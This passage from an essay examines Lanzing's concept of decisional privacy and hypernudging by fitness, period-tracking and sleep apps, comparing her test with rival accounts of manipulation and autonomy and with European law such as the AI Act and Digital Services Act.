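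They also describe how steering can do real damage. Recommendation software usually tracks what people click on, which reveals what they want at the moment but not what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a gaming addict who is trying to quit may keep seeing the latest games. If a drink-tracking app learned that its user taps on wine offers on Friday evenings and showed her more of them, it would work against the goal she installed it for, and she would actually lose autonomy. A prompt that gets her to order water instead serves her goal, even if the company sending it should not have known where she was.

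### Three objections and Lanzing's replies

Lanzing does not object to using data to support people's autonomy, but she argues that a technology can "never truly" do so while it violates both informational and decisional privacy. This is her reply to the suggestion that users might be getting a fair trade, giving up data for help in living as they want. She adds that most viable self-tracking products make money from data, so non-commercial ones are unlikely to become widespread.

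"Never" is too strong, because an app could help someone drink less, as she hoped, and also misuse her data. In her 2016 article, Lanzing wrote more cautiously that self-tracking technologies "often cancel out these benefits", which allows for cases where the user benefits overall. She gave a better reply in her dissertation, where, according to Cursor, she questioned whether personal data should be for sale at all. Most people accept the sale of bread but oppose the sale of organs at any price. If a record of someone's drinking is more like an organ than like bread, a fair price isn't enough to justify selling it. The comparison with organs needs more argument, though, since people who sell their data still have it.

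Lanzing also responds to the objection that people who use an app have consented to how it works. She argues that meaningful consent requires knowing what a company does, and that users rely on expectations formed before this kind of data collection existed. Companies also rewrite their policies and buy up idealistic start-ups. For example, the year after her paper appeared online, Google agreed to buy Fitbit for more than two billion dollars. Cursor notes that the deal included the database of users' health data. People who had agreed to share their step counts with Fitbit might now have to share them with an advertising company.

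This reply works well against the claim that users consent by clicking "accept". Yeung's distinction between data sharing and deception strengthens it, because even valid consent to data collection doesn't cover hidden steering. But the reply doesn't show that consent to hypernudging is impossible. A user who understands that the software will learn when she gives in to suggestions, knows who profits, and can change her mind later has consented to much of the steering. Lanzing complains that companies rarely offer those terms.

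The last objection is that people who dislike an app can stop using it. Lanzing points out that some can't afford an alternative that respects their privacy, and that others use trackers because an employer or insurer pushes them to. Above all, she thinks the objection makes individuals responsible for a political problem. According to TU Eindhoven, she holds policymakers, legislators and large technology companies responsible instead.

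Laitinen and Sahlgren warn against the opposite mistake of treating users as helpless. They quote the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people have "some residual control" over how far they use AI assistance, since they have no legal or moral duty to use it. Many people with a fitness app on their phone do have this control, but an employee whose boss hands out the wristbands has much less of it. Being free to leave doesn't make the steering acceptable, just as a boss's remarks about childrearing don't become appropriate because the employee could resign. But someone who knows what an app is doing and can easily delete it is at much less risk of losing autonomy than someone who can't.

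### If commercial health coaching becomes normal

The test depends heavily on what users can reasonably expect, and expectations change. Suppose that in ten years every fitness app sells insurance, and everyone knows it. If decisional privacy protects only what people actually expect, the practice will no longer violate it, simply because companies have repeated it often enough. Critics of American privacy law have a similar worry, since courts there measure privacy by society's reasonable expectations, which large companies can change by changing what people are used to.

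Lanzing's wording can be read in two ways. She writes that "we do not reasonably expect" companies to interfere in decisions about health, which sounds like a description of what people currently expect. She also writes of parties that "should not" reasonably be expected to interfere, which is a claim about what people are entitled to. Her argument depends on the second reading, because on the first, interference would stop being a violation once a company had repeated it often enough for people to expect it. But the second reading requires a standard for what is reasonable that doesn't depend on current habits. Without one, the argument is circular, because it would have to assume the steering is wrong in order to show that users shouldn't have to expect it.

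Even today, the standard can't be that companies stay out of people's health decisions. People pay personal trainers to interfere with their exercise and diet, and nobody thinks a trainer violates a client's privacy by telling them to do another set. The client chose the trainer, knows what the trainer is for, and can end the arrangement. It would be different if the trainer secretly took commission from a supplement company and recommended its powders. This suggests asking whether the user would accept the influence if she knew who was exerting it and what they gained, and had a real alternative.

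On that standard, normalisation would change some verdicts but not others. If everyone knew that fitness apps earned commission on insurance, the companies would be deceiving fewer people, and some users might be happy with the arrangement. Users who objected but couldn't find an app without the offers would still have a complaint, because they would have got used to the interference without agreeing to it. And a user who knew that apps earn commission still couldn't tell whether this evening's suggestion was for her benefit or the insurer's.

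## How later authors have used, changed or replaced Lanzing's test

Authors who cite Lanzing's paper don't always accept its argument about decisional privacy. Bjørlo (2024), in *Freedom from interference*, adopts the argument and uses it in marketing research. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, cite Lanzing for examples of hypernudging and for a point about accountability, but base their own argument on autonomy. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, addresses the same problem without citing her. The main rival to her test is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) judge online influence by whether it manipulates people. Roessler is also the philosopher whose theory of privacy Lanzing relies on.

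### Decisional privacy in marketing research

Lena Bjørlo of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology studied how marketing scholars define privacy. She examined 333 papers from leading marketing journals, 148 of which defined, explained or measured privacy or a related concept. Most of the 148 were about control over personal information. Some mentioned intrusion or a right to be left alone, but none used the term "decisional privacy", and she found no questionnaire scale for worries about interference in decisions.

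The gap matters because marketing researchers usually study privacy by asking people what worries them. A Fitbit user who resents the company's sales prompts but doesn't mind it knowing her step count would seem unconcerned about privacy on a questionnaire about data.

Bjørlo compares the two kinds of privacy to a shield that works in both directions, with informational privacy keeping personal information in and decisional privacy keeping undue influence out. She also points out that a company can steer someone whose data it has never collected by using data on many similar people, which strengthens Lanzing's case for keeping the two kinds apart. If a user refuses to log her drinking, an app could still guess from data on other people her age that Friday evening is a good time to show her a wine offer.

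Her definition of interference is less convincing. She counts influence as undue when it is coercive or manipulative, hidden, and aimed at subconscious processes rather than deliberation. She contrasts this with a physical shop, where a salesperson may push the products that earn a bonus and sweets may be within children's reach. She writes that such practices may be unfair but aren't undue, because they don't coerce customers or hide anything from them.

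On this definition, a boss who comments openly on an employee's childrearing doesn't violate decisional privacy. So Bjørlo keeps Lanzing's term but drops its dependence on relationships. The definition also seems to exclude coercion, which she describes elsewhere as an open form of influence. Her broader definition of consumer privacy works better because it includes people's right or ability to control interference in their decisions. Under that definition, an open offer that the user can't switch off would still count as a violation.

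Bjørlo sets out what a scale for decisional privacy should cover but doesn't build one. She also predicts that open influence protects decisional privacy partly by making people aware of it, a hypothesis left for later studies to test.

### Period-tracking apps after *Roe*

On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Activists immediately urged women to delete their period trackers. A gap in someone's record followed by a new period might suggest an abortion, though it could just as well reflect a miscarriage or an irregular cycle, and prosecutors could demand the record from the company. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, doesn't protect these records. Flo, a period tracker, promised an anonymous mode. Stardust, another tracker, rose to the top of Apple's US app store after promising encryption that would leave it with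 no data to hand over.

In her 2025 chapter, Lanzing surveyed what experts and app companies said at the time, mostly in large news outlets and medical publications. Nearly all treated the threat as a problem of protecting health data. She found it remarkable that the public debate didn't explicitly mention decisional privacy, although *Roe* had rested on it.

She objects that deletion and encryption are defensive. They may hide a woman's decision, but they don't restore her right to make it. Deletion also keeps data from clinics and researchers, and women have good reason to share it with them if they can do so safely, because medical research has long neglected women. Relying on encryption leaves companies to decide how far to protect their users from the state. Deleting one app also achieves less than it seems to, because searches, payments and location records can reveal an abortion too.

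The chapter changes the concept in two ways. In the 2018 paper, a company interferes by steering its users. After *Roe*, a state interferes by threatening to punish them, and the app only supplies evidence. No hypernudge is involved, so decisional privacy can be at stake in an app that never prompts anyone to do anything. Lanzing also pays much more attention to inequality. About a third of people who have abortions in the United States are Black, and most of those have low incomes, so prosecutions would probably fall hardest on people who already find it difficult to claim privacy. The original test considers only one user and one choice architect, so it cannot account for this inequality.

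The chapter gives less support for using the test to judge fitness apps, because even the narrow account of decisional privacy covers abortion and contraception. Lanzing's preferred remedy, a constitutional or human right that covers decisions and bodies as well as data, is also what American women had just lost. Lanzing accepts encryption as one tool among several, and in the short run it may be the only one available.

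### Children, and a right to form one's own thoughts

Smith and de Villiers-Botha, philosophers at Stellenbosch University, argue that hypernudging does more damage to children than to adults. They divide decision-making into an exploration phase, in which a person acquires the desires and values behind a decision, and an application phase, in which she makes it. An app that teaches a ten-year-old to judge each day by the calories she has burned may affect how she thinks about food at thirty, whereas an app that gets an adult to go for a run affects one decision.

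One of Smith and de Villiers-Botha's examples is Hello Barbie, a talking doll that came out in 2015 and is no longer on sale. In one game, it asked the child which shop in an imaginary town each relative would run. If the child said her father would run the pet shop, the doll asked which animals he liked best. According to Smith and de Villiers-Botha, the doll used such answers to draw out more information and to encourage the child to want more Barbie products.

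They would allow hypernudging of children only when it clearly benefits the child, and only by a party that society has mandated to look after the child and can hold to account. If a social media company noticed signs of depression in a teenager's posts, they would forbid it to prompt her to talk to her parents, even though that might help. Parents could not consent to commercial hypernudging on a child's behalf either, although data protection law in the European Union and South Africa relies heavily on parental consent. They are drawn to a "clean data slate", which would bar anyone from storing data on children below a certain age, but they concede that some exceptions would benefit children.

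This proposal addresses two gaps in Lanzing's test. It includes a step for deciding whether interference is justified, and it uses a mandate to determine who may interfere, which doesn't weaken as people's expectations change. It is harder to apply to adults, since a personal trainer's only mandate comes from the client.

There is little evidence that hypernudging can reshape children's values. The authors rely on Cambridge Analytica's campaign to discourage young people from voting in Trinidad and Tobago in 2010, and admit its effect is hard to determine. But children gain so little from commercial steering that even a modest risk may justify a ban.

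Faraoni, a legal scholar, argues that existing rights protect people who withhold information, or who hold and express an opinion, but don't clearly protect the process of forming one. He therefore proposes a right to mental self-determination for everyone, including a right not to be "hypernudged out of" it. He points out that new technology has led lawyers to recognise new rights before. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy in 1890, in response to instant photography and intrusive newspapers. Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to informational self-determination in 1983.

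Faraoni builds partly on a Council of Europe study, with Karen Yeung as rapporteur, that raised the possible need for such a right. It also warned that persuasive technologies can interfere with "both informational and decisional privacy", so a version of Lanzing's distinction had reached European policy discussions. A fundamental right would carry more legal weight than a philosophical test, but Faraoni leaves remedies in contract, tort and criminal law to future work. He also cites Hertz, who would rather reinterpret existing human rights than add new ones. Faraoni is concerned with hidden manipulation that exploits mental shortcuts, so his right would offer little protection to someone whose employer or app interferes openly.

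### Manipulation as a rival test

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. Influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They cite Lanzing for the observation that digital platforms are choice architectures that adapt to each user, but their test for manipulation doesn't depend on who is influencing the person or which area of her life is involved.

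In one of their examples, a banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website isn't manipulative, but it becomes so if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertiser picks out people it suspects of being depressed and shows them the banner at the hours when they probably feel worst.

This test covers some cases that Lanzing's handles poorly. Suppose a user invites a coaching app with no commercial motive to help her exercise. If the app secretly exploits her weaknesses to get her running, Susser and colleagues would say it harms her even though she gets fitter, because she no longer understands why she acts as she does. They add that a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm.

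Sax builds on this account in his dissertation on health apps and explains why he didn't make privacy his main subject. Companies need personal data to learn how to steer people, and privacy can keep that data from them. But this addresses only a precondition of manipulation, which makes privacy "a secondary problem". He looks instead at the relationship between app and user over months or years. Many health apps are free at first, so their makers need users to keep coming back and eventually pay. An app that has earned a user's trust and learns when she is discouraged can use both to support her or to sell her something. Sax concludes that for-profit health apps have the potential to manipulate, but doesn't claim that they always do.

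In her 2025 chapter, Lanzing names Sax among philosophers who worry that privacy dominates the debate. She mainly criticizes Tamar Sharon, who led the project she worked on at Radboud. Sharon's example is the pandemic's contact-tracing apps, which used well-encrypted technology from Apple and Google. The apps protected people's data but still made public health dependent on the two companies. Lanzing replies that critics like Sharon treat privacy as mere data protection, and that protecting decisional privacy requires more ambitious measures than encryption.

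That reply succeeds against Sax's point about fuel, which applies only to informational privacy. But Sax had already agreed with Lanzing, in a footnote, that decisional privacy can begin to address manipulation. He claims only that theories of manipulation and autonomy together can offer a more comprehensive approach. That is probably true of how steering works, which Lanzing's test covers in fairly little detail, but less clearly true of steering that nobody hides.

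His own dissertation contains a good example. The Dutch bank ING gave employees smartwatches, used the data to calculate a "Wellness Quotient" for each of them, and made the programme part of their annual evaluation. Employees who know all this aren't being manipulated as Susser and colleagues define it. If they had no real choice, the programme might be coercive, but milder pressure would be neither manipulation nor coercion. Lanzing's test easily covers the case, because an employer has no business supervising how its staff sleep and exercise.

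Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, rejects the manipulation test for a different reason. Standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, but in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody has one. For example, an engineer may program software to increase clicks, and the software may detect that lonely people click more at midnight. Graff instead proposes two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for genuine reasons, and those reasons must fit their commitments and life plans. He argues that social media algorithms are likely to undermine both, and concludes that platforms create wrongful risks to their users' autonomy.

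### One disclosed prompt, three verdicts

Suppose a sleep app records that a user has slept for less than five hours three nights in a row. At seven the next morning, it recommends a mattress from a partner company, with a notice that the app's maker earns a commission and that she is seeing the offer because of her sleep log. The software timed the offer for that moment because she tends to buy things when she is tired.

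| Version of the prompt | Lanzing's test | Susser and colleagues | Graff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app also discloses the timing, and she can switch offers off | No violation if she knowingly leaves them on | Not manipulation | Depends on why she buys |
| The app also discloses the timing, but she can't switch offers off | Probably a violation | Not manipulation | Depends on why she buys |
| The app doesn't disclose the timing | Violation | Manipulation, if the company meant to exploit her tiredness | Probably undermines her autonomy if tiredness makes her buy |

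Lanzing's test differs most from Susser and colleagues' account when an app is completely open about its influence but doesn't let the user refuse it. Disclosure alone doesn't satisfy Lanzing's test, as with the insurance offers in the drink-tracking app. Susser and colleagues hold that a user who understands who is influencing her, how and why can take that into account like any other influence, so the offers don't manipulate her, though they might annoy her.

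Applying Graff's conditions means looking at the user's reasons. The prompt gives her a good reason to replace her mattress if it is fifteen years old and she has been meaning to replace it, but not if she is sleeping badly because she has a new baby. Her reasons seem the best guide to whether she has lost any autonomy, but this test is hard to use on an app with a million users. A regulator can check for an off switch much more easily than it can find out each user's reasons for buying.

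Hidden timing brings the tests' verdicts closer together, but Graff's objection still applies. If the company told its software only to maximise sales, and the software found the pattern itself, it is unclear whether anyone intended to exploit the user's tiredness. Lanzing's verdict is the same either way, because the user can't control how the company uses her sleep log.

These authors wrote mainly about feeds, adverts and notifications, and conversational AI would complicate the comparison. A chatbot coach could give the user good reasons to buy the mattress while choosing the ones that have worked on her before, and each message would look like ordinary persuasion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot also changed opinions far more when it persuaded openly than when it did so covertly, so a test that depends on influence being hidden might miss the more powerful kind. Lanzing's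 questions about who is steering, and whether the user invited it, apply to conversations unchanged.

### How the tests compare with European law

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability. Faraoni explains that it left other kinds of manipulation to data protection, consumer and platform law. The Act adopted in 2024 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

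Lanzing requires neither distortion nor harm. Buying an unnecessary mattress is hardly a significant harm, so the ban would be unlikely to cover any version of the prompt, even the one that all three tests count against the app. It might cover an AI coach that covertly pushed someone with a heart condition into dangerous exercise. The Act is broader than the manipulation test in one respect, because the distortion can be an effect of the technique rather than its aim. But Lanzing's test centres on whether the influence comes from an appropriate party and whether the user has any control over who learns about her decisions, and the ban doesn't depend on either.

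Other European laws come closer. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even without significant harm, but it would help the tired user only if her sleep app counted as an online platform. Sax finds the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, more promising. He thinks its rules on misleading practices help, but he prefers its concept of undue influence, which he reads as covering companies that exploit a position of power over users by targeting their weaknesses.

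That reading would give the user a plausible complaint about the hidden timing. It might even help her when the company discloses everything, because a company that knows when she is exhausted has power over her whether or not it admits to using that power. But this is Sax's proposal for interpreting the directive, and a court might not accept it. Morozovaite (2023), in *Hypernudging in the changing European regulatory landscape for digital markets*, notes that policymakers are still uncertain how hypernudging works and what it does to people. That uncertainty makes a law that requires proof of distorted behaviour hard to enforce, and a requirement to provide an off switch would be easier to enforce.
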